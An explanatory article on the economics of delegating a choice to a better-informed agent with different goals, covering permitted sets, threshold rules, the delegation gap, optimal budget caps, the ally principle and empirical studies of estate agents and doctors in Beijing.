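# Delegating a choice to a better-informed agent with different goals

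## The delegation problem and its basic terms

In economics, the delegation problem arises when a principal must rely on a better-informed agent with different aims to make or propose a decision. The principal is the person who hands over the choice and bears its consequences, and the agent is the person who sees the options and proposes or takes one. Regulators face the problem when companies bring them proposed mergers, and investors face it when they follow a financial adviser. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly assuming that the principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only decide in advance what to accept.

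Take a chief executive who has money for one project and asks the manager of a division to propose it. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, use a case of this kind, in which the executive cares about shareholder value while the manager enjoys private benefits from certain projects. Suppose the manager knows of three candidates. Write x for what a project is worth to the principal and y for what it is worth to the agent:

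| Project | x (chief executive) | y (manager) |
|---|---|---|
| A larger building for the division | 2 | 9 |
| An automated packing line | 7 | 5 |
| A deal with a cheaper supplier | 10 | 1 |

If the manager proposes nothing, or the chief executive rejects the proposal, the status quo continues, and by convention it is worth zero to both. Both prefer every project in the table to the status quo, but they rank the projects differently, which is enough for economists to call their utilities misaligned. If free to choose, the manager proposes the building. The chief executive sees a project worth 2, which is better than nothing, and cannot know that a project worth 10 was also available. This is the information asymmetry, in which the agent knows the options while the principal knows at most how likely various options are.

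### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems by what the principal cannot see. Under hidden action, the principal cannot see the agent's conduct, typically how hard the agent works. A patient cannot tell whether a physician is being as diligent as possible, and a landlord cannot watch how carefully a tenant farms. Under hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent does and still not know whether it was the right choice. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which factory managers know what their plants can produce and have reason to understate it to get easier targets.

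The chief executive understands the building proposal but lacks information about the supplier deal, so the problem is hidden information. Delegation problems are mainly of this kind, though effort also matters when the agent has to work to find options. Older texts call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Both terms come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fitted only special cases. They are still used loosely. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), an annotated reading list, uses "moral hazard" for cases where an agent proposes what suits itself, although in Arrow's terms the problem there is hidden information.

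Bengt Holmström, whose early work founded the theory of delegation, ran into the problem before becoming an economist. Holmström (2016), in the Nobel Prize lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, recalls a first job as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Holmström toured the factories to collect data for a huge planning model that was supposed to help top management decide where to invest. The people with the data wanted to know which numbers would bring their own factory money. After some months, Holmström doubted the figures, partly on technical grounds and partly because of gaming, and suggested giving up the project.

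### Why payment for results is often unavailable

Contract theory's standard remedy for an agent with different aims is to pay for results. The principal offers a fee that rises with the outcome, so the agent gains when the principal does. If only the agent's effort is hidden and the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in effect rent the business to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps every gain beyond that sum and so has the right incentive to work.

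Many principals cannot use payments to influence the agent. A competition authority can approve or block a merger, but it cannot offer the companies more money for a better proposal, as Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) observe in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. Similarly, regulators of monopolies often lack the authority to tax or subsidise the firms they oversee, as Amador and Bagwell (2021) note in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers*. They find conditions under which a simple price cap is the best a regulator can do without payments, whereas a price cap is not optimal in the standard version of the same model, which allows payments.

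Even when a principal can pay the agent, rewarding performance may do harm. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an agent who divides attention among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. If only one task is rewarded, the agent gives up potential reward by spending time on the others, and so neglects them. Their leading example is a bonus for teachers whose pupils score well on tests. The bonus encourages teaching to the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. They show that a flat wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist.

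Holmström's lecture also describes Wells Fargo, an American bank that gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell customers additional products. Some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

Payment for results does not always backfire. The same lecture describes independent sales agents who work entirely on commission, which suits selling when sales are easy to measure. The theory leaves out such payments, an assumption that fits a regulator much better than a sales department. Armstrong and Vickers say explicitly that they are considering a case where rewarding a desirable choice is impossible or not credible. The assumption still allows a fixed fee, since the agent receives the same amount whichever project goes ahead.

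The principal can still permit or forbid decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard constraints as substitutes for incentive pay. They argue that the harder it is to measure what an employee does for the firm, the more tightly the firm should restrict what else the employee does. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) consider a principal who faces an informed, biased agent and cannot commit to payments that depend on the agent's choice. They show that designing the contract amounts to choosing a set of decisions and letting the agent take the one the agent likes best. This set is the permitted set, which other papers call the delegation set, permission set or eligible set.

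Prohibition also has drawbacks. Armstrong and Vickers cite an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) in which restrictions could reduce the agents' motivation, an effect their own model leaves out. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe a middle course from office bureaucracy, in which management can require extra paperwork for unwelcome proposals, making them more burdensome without banning them.

### The order of play

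In the version of the problem closest to the chief executive's, events run as follows.

1. The principal announces a permitted set and commits to it.
2. The agent observes the n options, with the payoffs x and y of each.
3. The agent proposes one option, or none.
4. The principal applies the rule, accepting the proposal if it lies in the permitted set and otherwise keeping the status quo.

Commitment means that the principal keeps to the announced rule even when breaking it would later benefit the principal. When choosing the rule, the principal knows the probability distribution from which the options are drawn, but not the options themselves. The agent's proposal is verifiable, meaning that the principal can check it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider both the case where the principal can check x and y and the case where the principal can check only x. The principal never sees the options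 that the agent withheld in either case.

A rational agent responds by proposing whichever permitted option has the highest y. Suppose the chief executive announces a threshold rule, which permits every proposal worth at least a stated amount to the principal, and sets the threshold at 5. This excludes the building, so the manager proposes the packing line, and the firm gains 7 instead of 2.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that announcing a permitted set of outcomes and asking for a single proposal serves the principal as well as any more elaborate procedure without a lottery, such as one that asks the manager for a full report on every candidate. In any such procedure, the agent sends a message that determines the outcome. The principal can instead permit exactly the outcomes that could result when the agent chooses messages in its own interest. Under the original procedure, the agent could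 have obtained any available option in this set by sending the right message, and it chose the message that led to the option it liked best. The agent therefore proposes that same option from the permitted set, and the principal gets the same outcome. For this reason, most of the theory can consider only single proposals and focus on what the permitted set should contain.

### First-best and the delegation gap

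The principal's loss from delegating is usually measured against the first-best, the payoff the principal would get by seeing every option and choosing in person. If the options are worth x₁, …, xₙ to the principal, the first-best is the average value of the largest, E[max(x₁, …, xₙ)]. It does not depend on the agent's payoff. Few principals could attain the first-best in practice, because they lack the time or knowledge to inspect every option.

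The delegation gap is the ratio between what the principal gets on average through the best delegation rule and the first-best:

delegation gap = E[x under the best rule] / E[max(x₁, …, xₙ)].

The name is a little misleading, since a gap of 1 means that delegation costs nothing and smaller numbers are worse.

In the example of the manager's projects, suppose the building and the packing line are always available, but the supplier deal is available only half the time. The chief executive knows these odds but not whether the deal is currently available. If the chief executive could choose directly, they would take the supplier deal when available and the packing line otherwise, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5. With a threshold of 5, the firm always gets 7, because the manager prefers the packing line even when the supplier deal is available. Raising the threshold to 8 forces the manager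 to propose the supplier deal, but the firm gets nothing when the deal is unavailable, so the average falls to 5. No other permitted set gives an average above 7. The delegation gap is therefore 7/8.5, or about 0.82.

### Two meanings of screening

Economists use the word screening for any rule that sorts good from bad, whether it sorts proposals or agents. Arrow's example of sorting agents is a public utility that knows what share of its customers are heavy users but not which ones. It offers a small package and a large one, and sets the price of the large one just low enough that heavy users prefer it. Customers then reveal whether they are heavy users by the package they choose. Similarly, insurers charge lower premiums to people who accept a higher deductible, which appeals most to those who expect few claims.

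Hajiaghayi and Shin, by contrast, use the term for the permitted set itself, which sorts proposals. The chief executive's threshold of 5 excludes the building no matter who proposes it. But the chief executive still can't tell whether the manager is devoted to the firm or to the comforts of the division, because a manager devoted to the firm who had found nothing better than the packing line would also have proposed it. A principal can therefore be protected against bad proposals without learning about the agent.

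### From agency theory to computer science

The complaint behind agency theory dates back to at least 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Formal work came two centuries later. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross described agency as one party (the agent) acting for another (the principal) in some domain of decisions, and asked what schedule of fees the principal should offer. Ross noted that superior information may be the reason for having an agent, but set that possibility aside and assumed that both parties had the same beliefs.

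Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, included the delegation of decision-making authority in their definition of agency and identified three costs of the relationship: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour, and a "residual loss" from decisions that still depart from the principal's interest. The residual loss, which they thought of in dollars, is closely related to the shortfall from the first-best in a delegation problem, which the delegation gap expresses as a ratio.

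Holmström's doctoral thesis of 1977 (some bibliographies say 1978) and a chapter published in 1984 shifted attention from paying the agent to limiting what the agent may do. In that model, every action is always feasible, only the agent observes the state of the world, and the principal chooses the range of actions to permit. The model led to the ally principle, the claim that an agent whose goals are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. Much of the economic research since then has been about when a single unbroken range is the best rule.

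Armstrong and Vickers (2010) started from merger policy instead, where companies choose which merger to propose from a pool that the authority never sees. They therefore gave their agent a limited set of projects, hidden from the principal, each with one payoff for the principal and another for the agent. Like Holmström, they looked for the best rule.

In 2018, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Kleinberg studied essentially the same model and asked how far the principal falls short of the first-best. They proved that when the options are independent draws from one distribution and none is worth less than the status quo, a well-chosen threshold secures at least half of the first-best. Their proof uses prophet inequalities, theorems that compare someone who must accept or reject values as they arrive with someone who sees them all beforehand. The later papers on Hajiaghayi and Shin's list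 mostly vary the assumptions, for example by making the principal pay to check a proposal or by letting several agents compete.

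## Why an agent who sees every option chooses for itself

Kleinberg and Kleinberg observe that an agent who can propose any option picks the one with the highest y, and the principal receives whatever x comes with it. In the chief executive's case, the manager's favourite project happened to be the worst of the three for the firm. How much a principal loses in general depends on how x and y are related across the options and how many options the agent has.

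Suppose the n options are independent draws from one distribution, and write m(y) for the average x among options worth y to the agent. The agent compares options by y alone. Once we know an option's y, learning that it beat the others therefore adds no information about its x. The principal's average payoff is

E[x of the proposed option] = E[m(max(y₁, …, yₙ))].

A wider search (a larger n) raises the highest y, so the outcome moves towards the top of the agent's scale. The principal gains if m is rising there and loses if m is falling.

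### Ten projects

Suppose the manager finds ten projects, and each is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the firm. A chief executive who saw all ten would take the best. The chance that all ten are worth less than t is t¹⁰, so the best is worth on average

∫₀¹ (1 − t¹⁰) dt = 1 − 1/11 = 10/11,

or about 0.91. This is the first-best.

Suppose the manager can choose without restriction and cares only about how near each project is to home, which has nothing to do with its value to the firm. Then x and y are independent, and m(y) is 0.5 for every y. The firm gets 0.5 on average, the same as if one of the ten projects had been picked at random, even though the manager has looked through all of them.

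If the two parties divide a fixed gain, so that y = 1 − x, the manager proposes the project that is worst for the firm. The firm's payoff is then the lowest of ten draws, which averages 1/11, or about 0.09. The chief executive would still prefer that project to the status quo.

| Number of projects | First-best | y independent of x | y = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
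| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The firm's entire loss comes from the manager's freedom to choose among several projects. With only one project, the manager's preferences do not affect the firm's payoff. When their interests are opposed, the firm gets exactly 1/n of the first-best payoff from n projects, so its share shrinks as the manager finds more of them. These figures apply when the firm delegates without any rule, and a well-chosen threshold would recover much of the loss.

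### Correlation and the width of the search

Most agents fall somewhere between sharing the principal's ranking and reversing it. A convenient way to study them is to let x and y each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with both payoffs measured in standard deviations from the average option. Let r be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. Zero now stands for the average option, and the status quo is so much worse that both parties want some proposal to go through. Then

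x = r·y + √(1 − r²)·z,

where z is also normal and independent of y. It stands for everything about a project that matters to the firm but has no bearing on the manager's payoff. Because the manager pays no attention to z, it averages zero in the chosen project. The principal is left with r times the highest y, which on average is r·eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The first-best is eₙ itself.

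| Number of projects | First-best (eₙ) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |

A wider search therefore helps the principal only in proportion to the agent's alignment. Going from 10 projects to 1,000 adds 1.70 when the chief executive chooses, and half that when a manager with r = 0.5 chooses. This manager has to search 1,000 projects to give the firm about what the chief executive could get by inspecting 12.

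The exact proportion depends on the normal distribution, which makes m(y) a straight line. If m bends, the correlation across all options can be a poor guide to the top of the agent's ranking, where the agent chooses. Suppose y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x equals y except in the top tenth of the manager's ranking, where projects are so lavish that they use up the firm's whole gain and x is zero. The correlation is still about 0.5. The firm gets 0.41 on average with one project and 0.49 with three. After that the average falls, to 0.29 with ten projects and almost nothing with a hundred, because the manager nearly always finds a lavish one. A chief executive who had only seen this manager choose from two or three projects could reasonably conclude that more searching would help the firm.

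### Error, indifference and opposition

An agent may make a disappointing proposal because of error, indifference or opposition. An agent in error wants what the principal wants but misjudges the options. An indifferent agent ranks the options by something unrelated to the principal's interest. An opposed agent does better when the principal does worse. Opposition doesn't require ill will, since a buyer and a seller are opposed over the price even if they like each other.

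The normal case can accommodate all three. So far the manager has known y exactly. Suppose instead that the manager has only an estimate of y, that a is the correlation between the estimate and the truth, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with x. The manager now picks the project with the highest estimate, and the principal gets

a × r × eₙ.

Under pure error, r is 1 and a is less than 1. Training the manager or supplying better data raises a, which moves the principal's payoff towards the first-best. Under indifference, r is 0, and the principal's payoff is zero however well informed the manager is. Under opposition, r is negative, so better information lowers the principal's payoff. With ten projects and r = −0.5, raising a from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from −0.38 to −0.77.

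Telling the manager more about x does not help either. A manager indifferent to the firm's interest who knew every x could use it only to break ties, and exact ties are rare when payoffs vary continuously. Slight concern for the firm helps only slightly. Suppose a manager gives the firm's interest a tenth of the weight of private benefits, and the two are independent and equally variable. The manager's payoff then has a correlation of about 0.1 with the firm's, and the manager delivers about a tenth of the first-best.

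A principal who sees only results may have trouble telling these cases apart, because a loyal manager with a = 0.5 and a perfectly informed one with r = 0.5 produce the same average at every n. Better data would fix the loyal manager's problem but not the other manager's.

Honesty about the chosen option fails for another reason. The principal still cannot see the alternatives, as in the model of Armstrong and Vickers. When y = 1 − x, a manager can propose a project worth 0.09 to the chief executive, report that value truthfully and hand over all the paperwork. A chief executive who knows that the manager's interests are exactly opposed can be certain that the other nine projects are better, but cannot name any of them, and rejecting the proposal brings zero. Only disclosing the other nine would help, and a manager who wants the worst of the ten accepted has no reason to do so.

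### Estate agents selling their own homes

To test whether human agents behave this way, researchers need to know what an agent would have chosen if they shared the principal's goals. Estate agents make this comparison possible because they sometimes sell their own homes. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared these sales with sales agents handled for clients. After adjusting for the houses' recorded features, it found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

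Their explanation is that agents have an incentive to persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the price of a $300,000 house. Holding out for an offer 3.7% higher would add about $11,000 to the price but only about $170 to the agent's commission, in return for more days of viewings and phone calls. The owner can see the current offer but knows much less than the agent about which offers might follow. Agent and client both prefer a higher price, but they differ over how long it is worth waiting for one. Agents also take longer to sell their own houses than their clients' houses, which counts against the simpler explanation that they work less hard for clients, since one would expect neglected houses to sell more slowly.

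A more serious rival explanation is that agents own nicer houses. Levitt and Syverson raised this concern and included 61 words and phrases from the property listings among their controls. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tested the explanation using far more of the text from listings in Atlanta and Phoenix. They excluded agents who had sold more than three of their own properties, since these were probably investors. Before controlling for the text, they found a premium of 3% to 4% for agent-owned homes, similar to earlier studies.

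They then used a statistical procedure to select about 600 words in each city that predicted either a home's price or whether an agent owned it. Phrases about new paint and new appliances strongly predicted agent ownership but only weakly predicted price, so selecting only words that predicted price could miss them and overstate the premium. With the selected words included, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected an economically significant effect in either city. The published version, by Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), also attributes the earlier premiums to omitted information about the houses.

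The 3.7% figure is therefore probably higher than what clients actually lose, though it is harder to say by how much. An agent who knows that fresh paint helps a sale may paint before selling their own house but never suggest it to a client. Comparing only houses with similar paintwork would then remove some of the difference in treatment that the researchers were looking for. The 1.7% that remains in Phoenix also casts some doubt on the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that agents do not exploit their clients.

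### Doctors who profit from prescriptions

An experiment can avoid the problem of houses that differ by sending the same case to different agents and changing only what the agents stand to gain. *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2012) did this with doctors in Beijing. Hospitals there could add 15% to the price of the drugs they sold, and doctors' bonuses often depended on hospital revenue. Some doctors also received kickbacks from drug companies. The patient is in a weaker position than the chief executive because patients can't judge even the treatment the doctor proposes, let alone the alternatives.

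The researchers trained 15 students to describe the same mild, flu-like symptoms, for which official guidelines did not justify antibiotics. The students made 300 visits to 60 hospitals in the winter of 2011–12. Five students went to each hospital, where one followed a basic script and the other four departed from it in a set way. The researchers assigned these roles at random.

| What the student did | Visits in which the doctor prescribed antibiotics |
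|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63.3% |
| Gave or offered the doctor a cheap pen | 50.0% |
| Mentioned reading that simple colds do not need antibiotics | 43.3% |
| Said they would buy any drugs at a relative's shop | 11.7% |
| Mentioned the reading and the relative's shop | 8.3% |

The study was designed to separate greed from more innocent explanations, such as doctors wrongly believing that antibiotics help. Doctors with that belief should prescribe antibiotics wherever the patient plans to buy them, but the prescription rate fell by more than four fifths when the hospital stood to lose the sale. Prescriptions for the stronger, more expensive class of antibiotics fell to zero.

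Another possibility is that doctors prescribe antibiotics because they think patients want them. The gift of a pen, which cost 1.4 yuan, was meant to test this. A doctor who wanted to return the favour and thought the patient wanted antibiotics should have prescribed them more often. Instead, the prescription rate fell from 63.3% to 50%, and doctors gave more helpful advice. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the drop was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for differences between individual students. Doctors also prescribed fewer antibiotics when students mentioned their reading, so beliefs about patients' wishes may have played some part, but the remark made little further difference once the profit was gone.

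Doctors who expected no sale also gave less advice and were less polite, so some may simply have lost interest in the patient. That would still be a response to the lost income, though a less calculated one. The journal version, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), limits its conclusion to young and healthy patients like the students in the study. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such experiments, reports an even larger effect from the same team, a fall from 85% to 14%.

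A kinder explanation for expensive prescriptions is that doctors choose better drugs for patients who can afford them. *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014) tested this explanation in Beijing's top-rated hospitals. Lu and an assistant posed as relatives of absent patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. They randomly varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the family would buy the drugs at the doctor's hospital. The table gives the average monthly cost, in yuan, of the drugs doctors prescribed for these two conditions.

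| | Family buys at the doctor's hospital | Family buys elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insured patient | 425 | 325 |
| Uninsured patient | 299 | 307 |

If doctors were being considerate, they would have prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients wherever the family bought them. But the difference was large only when the hospital sold the drugs, in which case the whole prescription cost 43% more for an insured patient than for an uninsured one. One of the imaginary patients also had raised triglycerides, a type of blood fat, but not enough to justify drugs under medical guidelines. If this patient was insured, 64% of doctors prescribed drugs for the triglycerides anyway when the hospital stood to profit, compared with 28% when it did not.

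Lu's study is smaller, with 196 visits and only two testers, one of them Lu. Currie and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version, pointed out that the testers sometimes saw the same doctor within a week, and that the results were no longer statistically significant without those visits.

The two experiments' results also seem to conflict for patients without insurance. The profit motive had no visible effect on what Lu's uninsured patients paid, but it had a very large effect on the students, whom the hospitals also knew to be uninsured. Cost may explain the difference. The students' prescriptions averaged about 105 yuan under the basic script, while Lu's patients faced about 300 yuan every month. Lu argues that a doctor who prescribes more than an uninsured family can afford risks losing the whole sale. The family cannot tell which drugs the patient needs, but its ability to refuse limits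 what a self-interested doctor will propose.

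## Limiting the range of actions the agent may take

A principal who can commit to a rule can announce beforehand which choices are open to the agent. An uninsured family, by contrast, can limit a doctor only by rejecting the prescription after hearing it. Holmström's model in *On The Theory of Delegation* is the simplest setting for working out how much freedom to allow. The agent chooses a single number, such as a budget, a price or a tariff. The best number for each party depends on the state of the world, which only the agent sees.

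Suppose the chief executive must decide a division's budget for next year. Write s for the budget, in millions of dollars, that would be best for the firm given the demand the division will face. The manager knows s, while the chief executive knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The manager enjoys running a larger division and would like a budget of s + b, where b is the manager's bias. If the division receives a budget of a, the payoffs are

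x = −(a − s)² and y = −(a − s − b)².

The loss is the square of the distance from the best budget, so missing it by $200,000 is four times as bad as missing it by $100,000. The first-best outcome has a loss of zero.

### Reporting to a formula

The chief executive could ask the manager to report s and then apply a fixed formula to the report. This is equivalent to letting the manager choose from a permitted set, as Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias*. As with project proposals, the chief executive could instead permit every budget the formula can produce. Conversely, the chief executive can turn any permitted set into a formula that gives, for each reported s, the budget the manager would have picked from the set, so the manager has no reason to lie.

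Suppose b is 0.1, and the chief executive tries to correct for it by subtracting 0.1 from whatever the manager reports. The manager wants a budget of s + 0.1 and gets it by reporting s + 0.2. The correction matters only near the top of the range. No report can exceed 1, so no budget can exceed 0.9, and the formula has the same effect as a cap of 0.9.

The equivalence holds only for deterministic formulas, those without a lottery. It also requires the chief executive to commit to the formula. If the chief executive could respond to the report at will, the situation would be what economists call cheap talk.

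### Finding the best cap

If the chief executive ignores the manager and fixes the budget alone, the best choice is 0.5. The expected loss is

∫₀¹ (0.5 − s)² ds = 1/12,

or about 0.0833. With full freedom, the manager always takes s + b, which costs the firm b² in every state. For b = 0.1 that is 0.0100, so even unlimited delegation is much better than deciding blind.

Now suppose the chief executive sets a cap of c. The manager takes s + b as long as this is below c, and takes c whenever s is above c − b. The expected loss is

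L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫_{c−b}^{1} (c − s)² ds = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. A lower cap would give up too much useful flexibility, and a higher one would allow too much overspending. At this cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0087 for b = 0.1.

With b = 0.1, the cap of 0.9 stops the manager from taking more whenever s is above 0.8. In those states s averages 0.9, so the cap is the budget the chief executive would choose knowing only that the manager wanted to exceed it. Ball and Gao show that the same condition determines the best cap for many other distributions and losses. A floor is unnecessary because the manager always wants at least b and so never uses smaller budgets. Economists therefore often write the best set as the interval from b to 1 − b.

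| Bias b | Loss without delegation | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

The cap removes 13% of the loss from full freedom when b is 0.1 and 53% when b is 0.4. Once b exceeds about 0.29, full freedom is worse than no delegation. Delegation with a cap remains worthwhile until b reaches 0.5, when the chief executive might as well fix the budget at 0.5.

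### When the permitted set should have gaps

With b = 0.1, the manager still overspends by 0.1 whenever s is below 0.8. The chief executive might try to reduce this by also forbidding budgets between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. A manager who wants 0.45 would then take 0.4, but one who wants 0.55 would take 0.6. When the manager wants a budget in this range, overspending is now spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. It still averages 0.1, but because losses are squared, the variation raises the expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0093.

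Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, uses this argument to show that the best set of allowed actions has no gaps even if losses are not squared, as long as each further increase in an error adds more loss than the last. Holmström had proved the result for squared losses.

The argument relies on all states being equally likely. A gap lowers the budget in states just below its middle and raises it in states just above. If the lower states are much more likely, the gap reduces average overspending, which may outweigh the extra variation. With squared losses and a constant bias b, a narrow gap helps exactly where the likelihood of s falls at a proportional rate above 1/b. For b = 0.1, the likelihood must drop by more than 63% with every increase of 0.1 in s. A smaller bias requires a steeper drop, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that intervals are best when the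 two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

Gaps in the permitted range can also help when the agent responds too little to the state. For example, a cautious manager might want a budget of 0.45 + 0.1s. Given full freedom, this manager always chooses a budget between 0.45 and 0.55, for an expected loss of 0.0675, and no interval of permitted budgets does better. If the chief executive permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the manager can't choose a middling budget and picks the higher one whenever s is above 0.5. The budget then depends more on what the manager knows, and the expected loss falls to 0.0208.

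Ball and Gao credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with the general result for the case where losses are squared, all states are equally likely, and the agent's favourite action is a linear function of the state. An interval is best unless the bias changes strongly with the state, in which case a set of two actions can be best. Martimort and Semenov (2006) kept the bias constant and found a condition on the likelihood of the states that makes an interval best. Alonso and Matouschek found the exact condition for an interval to be best with squared losses and any pattern of bias. Amador and Bagwell (2013) went beyond squared losses and applied their results to trade agreements that cap tariffs.

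There are fewer results on when a set with gaps is best. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, give sufficient conditions for the best set to consist of a few separate actions, or to combine separate actions with intervals. They describe the agent's choices as escalators and stairs. On an escalator, the agent takes its preferred action, which rises with the state, while on a stair it takes the same action over a range of states. It moves from one stair to the next at the state where it is indifferent between the two actions. Hospitals that ask volunteers to choose from fixed shifts offer a set of separate actions, as do charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

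### The ally principle and its exceptions

In the budget example, the interval from b to 1 − b shrinks as b grows, so a manager with goals closer to the firm's gets more discretion. This is the strictest form of the ally principle, in which a more biased agent's permitted set lies inside a less biased agent's. Some authors instead measure discretion by how much the agent's action varies. In another version, a principal should prefer to appoint the less biased of two candidates. The budget example satisfies all three versions.

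When the set of permitted actions can have gaps, a better-aligned agent need not get more discretion. A manager who wants 0.3 + 0.4s responds to the state much more than the cautious manager does, but the chief executive should still offer only the same two budgets, 0.25 and 0.75. The expected loss is 0.0208 with those two budgets and 0.03 with full freedom.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that the principle also weakens when only a few states are possible. Suppose the division will win zero, one or two contracts with equal probability, and the best budgets for the firm in these cases are 0, 0.5 and 1. If b is 0.25 or less, the chief executive should permit exactly those three budgets. A manager with b = 0.2 who has won one contract would like 0.7, but chooses 0.5 because it is closer to 0.7 than 1 is. The firm gets its best budget in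 every case, and a manager with b = 0.1, whose goals are closer to the firm's, would receive the same set.

With a larger bias, the chief executive has to space the options so that the manager isn't tempted to take the next one up:

| Bias b | Permitted budgets | Variance of the chosen budget | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.033, 0.567, 1.033 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
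| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.169 | 0.020 |

At b = 0.4, a manager with no contracts wants 0.4, halfway between the lowest two options, and is just willing to take the lower one. The top budget is higher than the firm ever needs, which makes it less tempting to a manager with only one contract. None of these sets contains another, and the most biased manager's budget varies the most. The version about appointments still holds, because the firm does better with a less biased manager. As the number of equally spaced states grows, the best set approaches Holmström's interval.

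Anesi and Seidmann compare such gaps to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to compromise on a manslaughter conviction. The judge forbids this unless they agree that the defendant committed manslaughter. If the evidence can only clear the defendant, prove murder or leave guilt of murder in doubt, the compromise is never the right verdict, so forbidding it does no harm.

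A less informed agent can also serve the principal better than an expert with the same bias. In the original budget example with b = 0.1, the manager might know only which quarter of the range contains s. The chief executive can then permit just the midpoints of the four quarters, which are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The manager would like 0.1 more than the correct midpoint, but the next midpoint is 0.25 higher, so the manager picks the correct one. The expected loss is 0.25²/12, or about 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 for a fully informed manager under the best cap. Anesi and Seidmann find that, with at least four states, for every intermediate level of bias some less informed agent serves the principal better than the expert. They credit Ivanov (2010) with the corresponding result for Holmström's model.

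### Agents who must find things out

In all these examples, the agent knows the state without effort. If learning it takes effort, the permitted set also affects how hard the agent tries. Szalay (2005) studied an agent who shares the principal's goals but must exert effort to learn the state, and found that the best set can have a gap in the middle. An uninformed manager of this kind would choose a budget of 0.5. If budgets near 0.5 are prohibited, an uninformed manager has to choose one that is probably too high or too low, so learning s becomes more valuable.

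Ball and Gao combine this problem with bias. Their agent chooses how much effort to put into an experiment, which either reveals the state or reveals nothing. In the budget example, an uninformed manager's favourite choice is 0.5 + b. If b is at most 0.25, the best set excludes budgets around that favourite, however hard information is to get. The best cap is also higher than 1 − b, because the chance to use a large budget gives the manager another reason to investigate. For larger biases, an ordinary interval can be best. When information is very hard to get, it can even help to permit one budget that both parties consider too high in every state.

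Semenov's *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (2012) also found gaps in the range of permitted actions for small and medium biases. In its model, the agent may be uninformed and has no way to become informed. The gap pushes an uninformed agent towards a less biased choice.

Ball and Gao find that, for a range of information costs, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. An unbiased manager and the chief executive agree that 0.5 is the best budget when nobody knows s. Forbidding that budget punishes the manager for not learning s, but it hurts the firm just as much. A slightly biased manager who doesn't know s prefers a different budget, which the chief executive can forbid while still permitting 0.5.

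A biased agent's advantage is small, at least in Ball and Gao's worked example. The ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045, whereas delegating to an informed agent remains worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. Near its largest, the gain over an unbiased agent is about 0.0007, which is less than a hundredth of the loss from not delegating at all. A bias of 0.027 does the same amount of harm when the agent is already informed. The result gives a principal reason to tolerate slight disagreement in an agent who has to do research, but little reason to seek out a strongly biased one.

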